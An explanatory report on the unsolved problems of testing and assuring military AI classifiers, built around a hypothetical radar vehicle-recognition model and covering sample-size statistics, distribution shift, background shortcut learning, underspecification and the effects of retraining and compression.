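# Interpretability, generalisation, uncertainty and compression: the unsolved research problems in assuring military AI systems

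## What testing a military AI system is supposed to show

Test and evaluation means collecting evidence about how military equipment behaves and judging that evidence against stated criteria. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* (2026), says its purposes are to understand systems, improve them, and assure that they are safe and fit for use. Armed forces have long tested aircraft, guns and radios in this way, and must now also test AI-enabled systems, meaning equipment or software in which a trained model performs at least one function, such as picking out vehicles in an image.

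A trained model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by an engineer, which makes it harder to infer good performance in the field from a good test result. Four unsolved scientific problems underlie this difficulty: whether performance carries over to new conditions, whether a model's stated confidence is reliable, whether anyone can establish why it gave a particular answer, and whether a compressed copy behaves like the original.

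### How a model learns

One hypothetical example is a model that sorts vehicles in radar images into ten types. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, in which a moving aircraft combines many radar echoes into one detailed picture, at night and in any weather. The model is similar to real classifiers that researchers have trained and compared since the 1990s on MSTAR, an American collection of 14,557 radar images covering ten types of military vehicle.

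The model is a mathematical function. It takes an image as a grid of brightness values and produces ten numbers between 0 and 1, one per vehicle type, that add up to 1. The type with the highest number is the model's answer, and that number is its confidence score. The function's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine how it calculates these scores from the image. Image models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and most parameters have no straightforward meaning that a tester could look up.

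Training sets the parameters. Developers start with more or less random values and training data, here radar images that people have labelled with the correct vehicle type. A program runs the images through the model and measures how wrong the outputs are. A common measure of this error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct type, which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 1.61 for a score of 0.2. The program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody specifies which features the model should use, so the parameters may come to respond to anything in the images that helps to lower the loss, whether that is a tank's turret or the ground around it.

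Good performance on the training images proves little, because a model with enough parameters can fit accidental details of those images, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore keep some images out of training and use them as test data. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a plain-language guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, compares testing on the training data to giving a student the exam paper and the answers together. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) calls for a validation set for tuning, a test set that developers and testers share, and an independent test set that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data.

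Suppose the vehicle model identifies the right type in 2,820 of 3,000 held-back test images. Its accuracy is 94%.

That figure describes only the model, which is one part of what an armed force would field. The other parts include the radar, the software that forms the image, the onboard computer, a screen, and an analyst who decides what to do with the answer. A wrong label may do no harm if the analyst catches it, while even a correct one is useless if it arrives after the aircraft has passed. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module, or even of a whole system, may not correlate directly with performance in operations. For this reason, the Pentagon's manual requires testers to examine the model again once engineers have integrated it with the other components and the people who use it.

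### From a test result to a decision

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system, which are often conflated in everyday speech. Testing produces data under stated conditions, such as 2,820 right answers out of 3,000. Evaluation judges the data against a criterion, such as a requirement that 90% of answers be right. An authority, typically outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system by weighing that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. A commander with no other means of finding enemy armour might reasonably accept a model that another commander would reject.

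The US Air Force has traditionally tested in two phases. Developmental testing checks a system against its technical specifications. Operational testing then has representative users try it in conditions as close as possible to combat, and a system that passes can be fielded. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) says this sequence worked well for 70 years but concludes that it fails for AI, where developers must keep retraining and retesting a model as operating conditions change.

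A verdict from either phase holds only for certain conditions. The operating envelope is the written set of conditions in which a system's makers claim it works. The UK Ministry of Defence's safety policy for equipment, *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), directs project teams to set the envelope during concept and design and to update the risk assessment if they plan to use the equipment outside it. For an aircraft, the envelope might be a range of altitudes, speeds and weather. For the vehicle model, it might be the ten vehicle types, open grassland, and a radar pointed down at 15 to 30 degrees.

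A machine learning system's envelope does not offer the same protection as an aircraft's, though the two look similar when written down. An aircraft's behaviour generally changes smoothly within its envelope, and engineers can use physics to predict where it will not, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that in most cases machine learning has no comparable theory. A system can produce unacceptable results at scattered points well inside its stated limits.

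### The assurance case and its weak point

Engineers write an assurance case to connect a test score with a claim about how a system will perform in the field. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. The paper's top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. British safety policy similarly calls for a documented argument, with evidence, that equipment is safe within its specified uses and environments.

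A modest case for the vehicle model might start with the claim that, over open grassland, the system names the vehicle type correctly at least nine times in ten. The evidence is the 94% score. To argue that the score supports the claim, someone must show that the test images resemble those the aircraft will collect, and that the software tested is the same as the software on the aircraft. They must also defend average accuracy as the right thing to measure.

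Richard and colleagues argue that the problem lies in this connecting argument. Test evidence comes from a particular test article under particular conditions, using selected sample points and measures. It supports a claim about the fielded system only to the extent that each of these corresponds to operational reality. If nobody examines that correspondence, a programme can have a clear claim and many test results but still lack a good reason to believe the claim. Their analysis covers agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps with tools and memory, and excludes simple classifiers. The problem has the same structure for classifiers, though agents make it worse.

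Nobody can exhaustively test either ordinary software or a trained model. With ordinary software, however, engineers can also trace a requirement through the design to the code that implements it, and then check that code. In a trained model, as Dstl explains, the training data capture a large share of the requirements, and capture them imprecisely. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) identifies low-level requirements and their verification as the area where AI differs most from traditional software, which makes the safety risks difficult to quantify. Assurance of a trained model therefore has to rely more on test results, even though they are weaker evidence than they are for ordinary software.

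The guidebook gives five reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components:

- Model outputs are unpredictable in practice. For many methods, errors follow no predictable statistical distribution, so testers cannot forecast where the next one will fall.
- Small changes in the input can change the output sharply. Testers may even be unable to recreate the exact input that caused a failure.
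- Some models are complex and opaque, and their own developers understand the inner workings poorly.
- Parameter spaces have a great many dimensions. The guidebook uses the phrase for a model's internal numbers and also for the conditions of use. Just five conditions with ten settings each make 100,000 combinations, against 3,000 test images.
- Outputs depend on the training data in complicated ways. A gap in those data may cause a failure that no inspection of the program code would reveal.

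The guidebook adds that developers rapidly change the configuration of such systems, so results may describe a version no longer in use. Testing still has value, but testers cannot cover every possibility and must generalise from a sample, and the five reasons make that generalisation less reliable.

### What a score of 94% leaves open

The most obvious uncertainty is whether the 94% would hold somewhere else. A vehicle among trees returns a different radar image from the same vehicle on grass. Specialists use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the data a system is developed on and the data it meets in use. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured its effect with radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. When training and test images came from the same mix of scenes, the best of ten models scored 96.4%. When the training images showed only sandstone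 and bare soil, and the test images showed city, factory and woodland, that model scored 19.5% and none of the ten exceeded 34%. The experiment with different scenes also used fewer training images (19,584 against 68,091), which probably explains part of the fall. It can hardly explain most of it, because the same model scored 89.2% when trained on 27,711 images from one radar frequency band and tested on images from another.

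The 180 wrong answers would matter less if they had low confidence scores, because the system could pass those images to an analyst. That works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and the accuracy figure does not guarantee this. An eleventh vehicle type is a harder problem. The ten scores must add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so the model cannot output "none of these" and may give a high score to a label that cannot be right. The National Academies committee considered it certain that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data. Those conditions are hard to recognise because, as Dstl notes, testers have no simple rule for how far an input may differ from the training data before the model's answer becomes unsafe to use.

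A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. According to *SAR Image Dataset of Military Ground Targets with Multiple Poses for ATR*, some published methods classified MSTAR images well even with the targets hidden, which suggests that they relied on something other than the vehicle. Liu and colleagues describe a correlation in MSTAR between vehicle and background, and note that most of its public images come from a single location. If the invented model had learned from the background in this way, its 94% score would be accurate for the test images but almost worthless in the field, because an enemy will not keep each type of vehicle on its own kind of ground. The score alone is not enough to distinguish such a model from one that responds to the vehicle's shape. Testers also need a way to find out which features of the image, or which computations inside the model, produced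 the answer.

Finally, the model on the aircraft may not be the model that was tested. Developers train models on large computers and often have to compress them to fit a small one, for example by storing their parameters as less precise numbers. The Department of Defense manual tells evaluators to consider the potential effects of compression. Repeating the accuracy test on the compressed copy is necessary but may not be enough. If the original and the copy each get 180 of the 3,000 images wrong, they could disagree on as many as 360, if their errors fall on different images. An assurance case that relied on knowing where the original fails would then not apply to the compressed copy.

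### What is particular to defence

Makers of medical scanners and self-driving cars face versions of these problems too, but they have advantages that armed forces often lack, including easier access to data. Even so, the 40-type radar collection took nearly two years to produce, including six months for eight people to acquire the images and about four months for 14 labellers and two inspectors to annotate them. The vehicles were civilian, and the researchers could position them as they liked. They could not do this with an opponent's newest armour, and any images of it are likely to be classified. More than half of the studies in this field still rely on the MSTAR images from the 1990s. Simulation can fill some of the gap, but *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* cautions that it introduces its own assumptions into the data.

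Opponents also change the conditions on purpose. They can use nets, decoys and jamming, or make small changes to the input that are designed to produce a wrong label. A failure that is rare in a random sample of test images may become common once an opponent has found it. Trials can anticipate only some of these tactics. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that live or isolated virtual tests cannot usefully represent advanced adversary systems, and that British ranges cannot easily reproduce a contested electromagnetic environment. It adds that satellite surveillance now persistently undermines the security of real-world trials, so a realistic test may reveal information to an opponent.

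Aircraft and other platforms also place tight limits on the size, weight and power of their computers, so models often have to be compressed. Forward units may lack the high-bandwidth links that commercial operators use to send back data and receive a retrained model, so a fault that a car company could correct overnight might remain in a military system for much longer.

Military AI systems need stronger evidence because their errors can have serious consequences. The National Academies committee gives the example of a mislabelled object that later informs a targeting decision. The vehicle model's 180 errors could likewise differ in seriousness. Confusing two kinds of truck may change nothing, while mistaking a truck for a rocket launcher could get its driver killed, but an accuracy figure counts each as one mistake. Dstl identifies a danger in delay as well as in using a system while it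 is still unsafe, since using it too late means missing benefits it could have offered.

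## What a limited number of trials can prove

Even when test conditions match real use exactly, the number of trials limits what a test can prove, and simple probability is enough to calculate that limit. The calculations below treat the test images as a random sample of those the aircraft will collect. Distribution shift often makes this assumption false, so the results are the most that a given number of trials can prove.

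### How many trials a claim needs

The vehicle model identified 2,820 of 3,000 test images correctly, or 94%. A different random sample of 3,000 would have produced a slightly different score. The typical size of this variation, the standard error, is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 3,000), or 0.43 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the model's estimated accuracy is 94% with a margin of error of ±0.85 points, well above a requirement of 90%. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, so halving it would take 12,000 images. It is also wider for any subgroup. If the test set has 300 images of each vehicle type, a type with 94% accuracy has a margin of ±2.7 points.

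Rare but serious errors need a different calculation, because a test may contain none. Suppose a commander will accept the model only if it mistakes a truck for a rocket launcher in fewer than 1 in 1,000 truck images. Let p be the probability of that error on one image. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing n images without the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly want a model that just misses the requirement to have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

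n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 the result is 2,994.2, so testers need 2,995 truck images without any such errors. For small p the answer is close to 3/p. A requirement of 1 in 10,000 would take 29,956 truck images, about twice as many images as the whole MSTAR collection contains.

A criterion that allows one error needs more images, about 4,740, because (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ must then fall to 0.05. Testers have to choose between the two criteria before they start. If they plan for 2,995, see one error and then extend the test to 4,740, a model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has nearly an 8% chance of passing.

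*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" in a bound on the failure rate means that, if the rate were above the bound, a failure-free run as long as the one observed would have at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

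The formulas also apply only to independent trials, and radar images are often not independent. Classifications of one vehicle's images from a single pass of the aircraft tend to be right or wrong together. If the 3,000 images come from 150 passes with 20 images each, and outcomes within a pass have a correlation of 0.2, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. The test then carries as much information as 625 independent images, and the margin around 94% grows to ±1.9 points. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) makes a similar point about a car's safety monitor, whose successive decisions are at best approximately independent. Assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation, using a method from *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent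 Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Life-critical aircraft software may be required to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how much testing it would take to demonstrate this. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Removing faults one by one and extrapolating the improvement did not help either. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

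Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier reason to trust it, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. They also examined other kinds of evidence, including good development practice, redundant versions of a program and mathematical proof. Combining these with test results supported somewhat stronger claims, but those claims were still far weaker than the most critical systems required.

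Both arguments assume a constant failure rate and representative test inputs. Littlewood and Strigini's even-odds result also assumes no strong prior belief. Butler and Finelli's longest durations assume that testing runs no faster than real operation. They identified an exception in which a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, which reduces the expected wait to 1.32 years. The vehicle model partly fits this exception, because a computer can classify stored images much faster than an aircraft can collect them, but labelled images are scarcer than computing time.

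Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set any fixed numerical limit, although others had often attributed figures such as 1 in 10,000 to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can do. They added that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but that this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the means of deciding whether an output is right. For the vehicle model, the oracle is a set of human labels. If 1 label in 200 is wrong, adding more images labelled in the same way cannot establish an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

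The classic argument is therefore a poor reason to give up on measurement altogether. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at Dstl, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Military requirements may also be less extreme than those for airliners. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because designers give up some safety from faults to gain protection from the enemy. A well-funded trial can test a requirement of 1 in 1,000, provided the testers can obtain the images.

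### Choosing which conditions to test

Testers can learn more from a limited number of trials by planning which conditions to combine. Suppose they want to know how ground, radar angle and range affect accuracy, with two settings of each and 800 images in total. If they start from a baseline and change one condition at a time, they have four groups of 200, and each comparison uses 400 images. If they collect 100 images for each of the eight combinations, every comparison uses all 800. This simple designed experiment also shows whether one condition changes the effect of another.

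Using designed experiments to predict performance between the tested settings is risky because it assumes that performance changes smoothly from one setting to the next. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that, for machine learning, this assumption tends to make testers overestimate how predictable a system is and miss its worst behaviour. It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst cases, testers can run a search, usually in a simulator, that uses each result to choose the next input. They cannot estimate a failure rate from the failures it finds, because the search deliberately looked for them.

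With more conditions, even one test of each combination becomes expensive. Four conditions with three settings each make 3⁴ = 81 combinations. There are six ways to choose two of the four conditions, and each choice has nine pairs of settings, which makes 54 pairs. Every test covers six of them, so nine well-chosen tests can cover them all:

| Test | Ground | Radar angle | Cover | Side facing the radar |
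|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grass | 15° | None | Front |
| 2 | Grass | 22° | Net | Side |
| 3 | Grass | 30° | Trees | Rear |
| 4 | Sand | 15° | Net | Rear |
| 5 | Sand | 22° | Trees | Front |
| 6 | Sand | 30° | None | Side |
| 7 | Snow | 15° | Trees | Side |
| 8 | Snow | 22° | None | Rear |
| 9 | Snow | 30° | Net | Front |

Engineers call such a table a covering array. Covering every triple takes 27 tests. The saving grows with the number of conditions and settings. Five conditions with ten settings each have 100,000 combinations, but about 120 tests cover every pair. One image per row would prove little, since a model that fails half the time in some combination would pass a single trial half the time. If testers spread 3,000 images over the nine rows, each row gets about 333 images and a margin of error of roughly ±2.6 percentage points. If they spread the same images over all 81 combinations,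 each would get 37 and a margin of nearly ±8 points.

The method assumes that most failures arise from interactions among only a few conditions, as *TestifAI* (2026) notes. The nine tests above would miss a failure that occurs only with snow, a net, a 15° angle and a rear view. The guarantee also depends on how testers define the conditions, as *M³-Test* (2026) notes for models that answer questions about images. If testers merged ground and cover into a single condition with nine settings, covering every pair would take 27 tests instead of nine. High coverage also does not guarantee that a test suite finds faults. *M³-Test* cites evidence that increasing the coverage of a network's internal activations does not always reveal more defects, and therefore judges test suites by the failures they expose.

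### Adding simulated trials

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but a simulator may consistently make a task too easy or too hard. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this with a small number of real trials. They run the system in many simulated scenes and repeat a random subset in reality. For each repeated scene, they subtract the simulated score from the real one, then add the average difference to the average simulated score. If the vehicle model scored 97% on 10,000 simulated scenes, and 3 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation on 300 repeated scenes, the estimate would be 94%.

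In their experiments with robots that handle objects, this approach needed 20–25% fewer real trials to reach similar bounds on performance. The scenes must be a random sample of those the system will face, and each real trial needs a matching simulation. The simulator must also predict individual outcomes well. For a model with a real error rate of 6%, this correction improves on real trials alone only if simulated and real outcomes differ in fewer than about 6% of paired scenes. Badithela and colleagues include a case in which the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help. Radar simulation could easily have the same problem, since it adds its own assumptions to the images.

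Simulators can also differ in detail and in how much computation they need. *SimFusion* (2026) describes a method for testing automated driving that predicts when a less detailed simulator will agree with a more detailed one, and uses the more detailed one selectively. The method found more failures than testing with a single simulator, which makes it useful for debugging. But again, the number of failures found this way is not an estimate of how often they will occur.

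In defence, combining evidence of different quality is also an organisational problem. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers each work at a different level of realism, and the government may have no access to a company's data. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, propose treating the results from all these groups as one "body of evidence". They illustrate this with a system that finds people and vehicles in drone video, using blurred footage and a cheaper drone's camera as less realistic stand-ins. They say the computational methods for combining such sources still need to be established, so testers cannot yet use the proposal to decide how much weight to give results from blurred footage.

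### Counting earlier evidence

Bayesian statistics lets testers express what they knew before the trials as probabilities and update them with each result. But few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask only for a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, and then calculate with the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with that belief.

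Suppose testers with that belief want to be 95% sure that the vehicle model's truck error rate is below 1 in 1,000. In the least favourable case, the rate is either 1 in 10,000, with 90% probability, or 1 in 1,000, with 10%. The odds in favour of the lower rate start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each image without an error multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999, so about 830 error-free images are enough, compared with 2,995 under the classical formula. If the initial confidence in the lower rate is only 10%, the same calculation gives about 5,710 images.

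The reduction in testing is therefore justified only if the initial belief is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for a car, evidence for that belief might come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. A classifier on its own offers little comparable evidence. Earlier test records also need to include the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad found that relying on failure counts alone can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to be cautious.

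### What retraining does to the count

These counts apply to one set of parameters. Retraining can change every parameter at once, and the new model may fail on images that the old one classified correctly. Littlewood and Strigini described a similar problem with repairs to ordinary software. A repair may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much less reliable it makes the program, and confidence returns only after a long run without failures. Engineers can inspect such a repair line by line, which they cannot do with a retrained model.

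The strictest response to a new version is to start the count again from zero. A computer can quickly run all 3,000 stored images through it. But if developers study the 180 errors and retrain until most disappear, the score no longer estimates performance on new images. Live trials with the aircraft, radar and analyst are harder to repeat and more expensive.

Zhao and colleagues show how to use trials of an old version as partial evidence for a new one. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. Together with a strong prior belief in the car's safety, this record supports a claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If its makers then update it and are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million. At 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the original car did, because the strong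 belief in the old design no longer applies directly to the new one. If the vehicle model had passed its 830 images and developers then retrained it, they would need about 240 new images at 99% confidence and about 2,190 at 80%, using the same formula.

It is hard to see how an assessor could justify 99% confidence in a retrained model. A comparison on stored images helps only with errors common enough to appear among those images. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) also argue, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, that assessors need not either reuse all the old evidence or discard it. In their example, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in winter replace about 120 in summer, given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. But the car's software stays the same in this example, and they leave software changes to future work, so the ratio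 does not carry over to a retrained model.

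## Why performance in tests may not carry over to operations

A large test shows how well a model performs on images like those in the test, but it provides very little evidence of how the model will perform on other kinds of images. The vehicle model scored 94% on 3,000 images from the same collection as its training data. Images taken from an aircraft over another country will show different ground from different angles, and people may have tried to hide the vehicles.

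### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift can take several forms, which cause different kinds of error. The most familiar is covariate shift, a change in the inputs. A T-72 tank looks different under trees, on new ground, from a new radar angle, in snow or under a camouflage net, but the correct label is still "T-72".

Class frequencies can change even if every vehicle looks the same as before. Suppose the test set has 300 images of rocket launchers and 300 of trucks, and the model recognises 97% of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers. Leaving the other eight types aside, it reports 294 launchers, and 291 of those reports, or 99%, are correct. On a supply road with 100 trucks for every launcher, only about half of the model's launcher reports would be correct, even with the same error rates. Testers could do this arithmetic in advance if they knew the new proportions,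 but they rarely know an opponent's mix of vehicles.

The meaning of a label can also change. If headquarters decides after training that a truck carrying rocket tubes counts as a launcher, some answers that used to be right become wrong. A program that compared old and new images would not detect this, because the definition changed and the images did not.

The last kind of shift is a new class, such as an eleventh type of vehicle, which the model can only mislabel.

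In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) point out that most methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs deal only with new classes. Some researchers defend this choice by arguing that a good classifier should cope with changed inputs by itself. Rainey and colleagues, who work mainly for US Navy and Air Force laboratories, reply that such classifiers do not seem to exist yet, and results from radar support them.

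### A bound that testers can rarely use

Learning theory offers a general limit on how much worse a model can do in a new setting. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the standard version in 2010:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + d + λ

The term d measures the distance between the two settings for models of a given kind. Any two such models will disagree on some share of the old images and some share of the new ones, and d is the largest gap between those two shares that any pair can produce. The irreducible term, λ, is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single model of this kind could achieve.

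The proof compares the vehicle model with the ideal model, the one with that lowest total error. In the new setting, the vehicle model can be wrong only where the ideal model is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most d more often than in the old setting, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and d gives the bound.

Suppose the vehicle model has a 6% error rate on grassland, and the ideal model has error rates of 2% on grassland and 5% in woodland, so λ is 7%. If the most divergent pair of models disagrees on 10% of grassland images and 40% of woodland images, d is 30 percentage points. The bound on the vehicle model's error rate in woodland is then 43% (6 + 7 + 30), though the true rate could be far lower.

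Testers would struggle to estimate these numbers for a real operation. Estimating d takes images from the new setting, which nobody has before the operation starts. Estimating λ also takes correct labels for those images, and a tester with enough labels could measure the model's error directly, without the bound. Large neural networks are also so flexible that some pair of them will probably agree on nearly all the old images and disagree on nearly all the new ones. That pushes d towards 1, and at 1 the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

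The bound is more useful as a check on an assurance case. A low error rate in testing supports a claim about a new setting only if there is reason to think d and λ are small. The makers of the vehicle model would have to argue this in words, since they cannot show it by calculation.

### Learning the ground instead of the vehicle

Radar target recognition is a good example of the problem because researchers have studied one dataset, MSTAR, for more than 25 years. In the standard experiment, a model trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal and is then tested on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks score about 99%.

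A network can get much of that score from the background alone. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains that the radar often imaged all the vehicles of one type against the same background. The echoes from the ground, known as "clutter", therefore differ subtly from one vehicle type to another in MSTAR, and a network can lower its loss by responding to these differences. The test images contain the same clutter, so this shortcut does almost no harm to the standard test score, as *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) notes. It fails only when the vehicles move somewhere else. This pattern, called shortcut learning, is common in machine learning. A well-known example is a model that tells wolves from huskies by whether there is snow in the background.

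Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, traces the first warnings about MSTAR to 2004. To demonstrate the problem, Shaya blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on the frames alone. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

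This does not prove that a network with access to the whole image relies on the ground. A network that Shaya showed only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5%, so the vehicle also contains enough information. An earlier experiment that Shaya cites tested the question more directly, by removing the clutter from images shown to an already trained classifier. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as far as when the vehicle was hidden. But a vehicle on a blank background is an unfamiliar input, which may account for some of the fall.

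Moving the vehicles to new scenes is a cleaner test. Shaya used the same 40 civilian vehicle types and the same change of scene as Liu and colleagues. The vehicles appeared on sandstone and bare soil in training, and in city, factory and woodland scenes in the test. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

| What the network sees | Accuracy on training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
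| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing most of the background raised accuracy on new scenes by 8 points, so the ground was causing some of the errors. But the accuracy of a network given little except the vehicle still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some ground remained in its input, an 80-pixel square, because the typical vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels across. The training data were also limited, since the bare-soil images covered only 11 of the 40 types. A vehicle's own echoes also change with the ground, because radar waves bounce between the two.

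More radar data during training did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the experiments with SARATR-X, a network whose developers had first trained it on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds. SARATR-X scored 79.2% from the background alone, about 6 points more than the original network. The standard MSTAR test did not reveal this difference, because both networks scored 99.1% on it. On new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8%.

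Shaya recommends that researchers publish background-only and vehicle-only scores next to every accuracy figure. This requires two extra training runs, which cost little compared with almost anything else in a military test programme.

### Equal scores, different models

A test can also fail to distinguish between models that will behave very differently in the field. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the training data about equally well, and which one a developer gets depends partly on chance factors, such as the random values from which training starts. All of these models do well on test images from the same source as the training images, so such images cannot tell them apart. Their answers diverge where the training data did little to constrain them. Researchers call this underspecification.

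Rainey and colleagues demonstrated it with SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs 1,345 measured radar images of ten military vehicle types with simulated copies. They trained 50 networks on simulated images with added noise. The networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. The researchers then examined four of them closely:

| Network | Simulated test images | Measured images | Measured images, steeper angle |
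|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.7% | 69.0% | 26.3% |
| B | 93.7% | 79.9% | 67.5% |
| C | 94.3% | 81.1% | 44.7% |
| D | 96.1% | 87.2% | 80.7% |

The scores of networks A and D differ by 0.4 points on simulated images, 18 points on measured ones and 54 points at the steeper angle. Rainey and colleagues chose the four networks to span the range of results, so four picked at random would probably differ less. The steep-angle test had only 114 images of two vehicle types, which gives each score a margin of error of about ±8 points, but neither this nor the choice of networks comes close to explaining the 54-point gap.

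Networks B and C perform almost equally well on measured images, but B is 23 points better at the steeper angle. Testing a model in one new condition is therefore not enough to establish how well it will perform in another.

A larger test of the same kind would not help, since 10,000 simulated images already failed to separate A from D. Retraining also looks riskier, because if the makers of the vehicle model retrain it and it scores 94% again, they may have replaced a network like D with one like A. One precaution is to train several copies and compare them on images chosen to differ from the training data. If the copies disagree widely, their behaviour in those conditions depends on chance rather than on the training data. Picking the best copy is also reasonable, but its score on the images used to pick it will be inflated, so testers need fresh images to check it.

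### Angles the training data missed

An operating envelope usually lists ranges, such as radar angles from 15 to 60 degrees. It is natural to assume that a model tested at both ends of a range will also work in between. Shaya tested this assumption on the 40 vehicle types by training networks on images at some of four angles (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees) and testing them on images at the others. Each network was trained on 230 images per type, however many angles they covered.

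Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on held-back images from that angle. Across all the combinations, average accuracy was 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees away and 26% at 45. Training at angles on both sides of the test angle helped little. A network trained at 15 and 60 degrees scored 58% at 30 degrees and 57% at 45, compared with 73% at its training angles. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help on average, though Shaya did not test whether a larger collection would.

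Including an angle in the training images for only some vehicle types was worse for the other types than leaving it out entirely. In one experiment, 30 of the 40 types had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, while the other ten had them only at 15. The network scored 9.0% on those ten types when tested at 60 degrees, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. It seems to have learned that any image taken at 60 degrees must show one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle, and it gave one of those labels to 89.5% of the images of the other ten.

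Armed forces are likely to have this kind of uneven collection, with many images of their own vehicles and few of an opponent's. The 30 well-covered types scored 69% at 60 degrees, so a test with few of the missing vehicles would make the network look much better than it is. Shaya describes the errors as confident misidentifications, although the experiment counted labels and did not report confidence scores. The proposed remedy is for software to compare the aircraft's radar angle, which is always known, with that of the nearest training images of each candidate type, and to pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

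### Training on simulated images

Simulation can in principle fill such gaps. A developer with a 3D model of an opponent's vehicle can produce its radar image from any angle and on any ground, without access to the vehicle itself. But simulated images differ from measured ones, so a model trained on simulated images faces a distribution shift as soon as it enters service.

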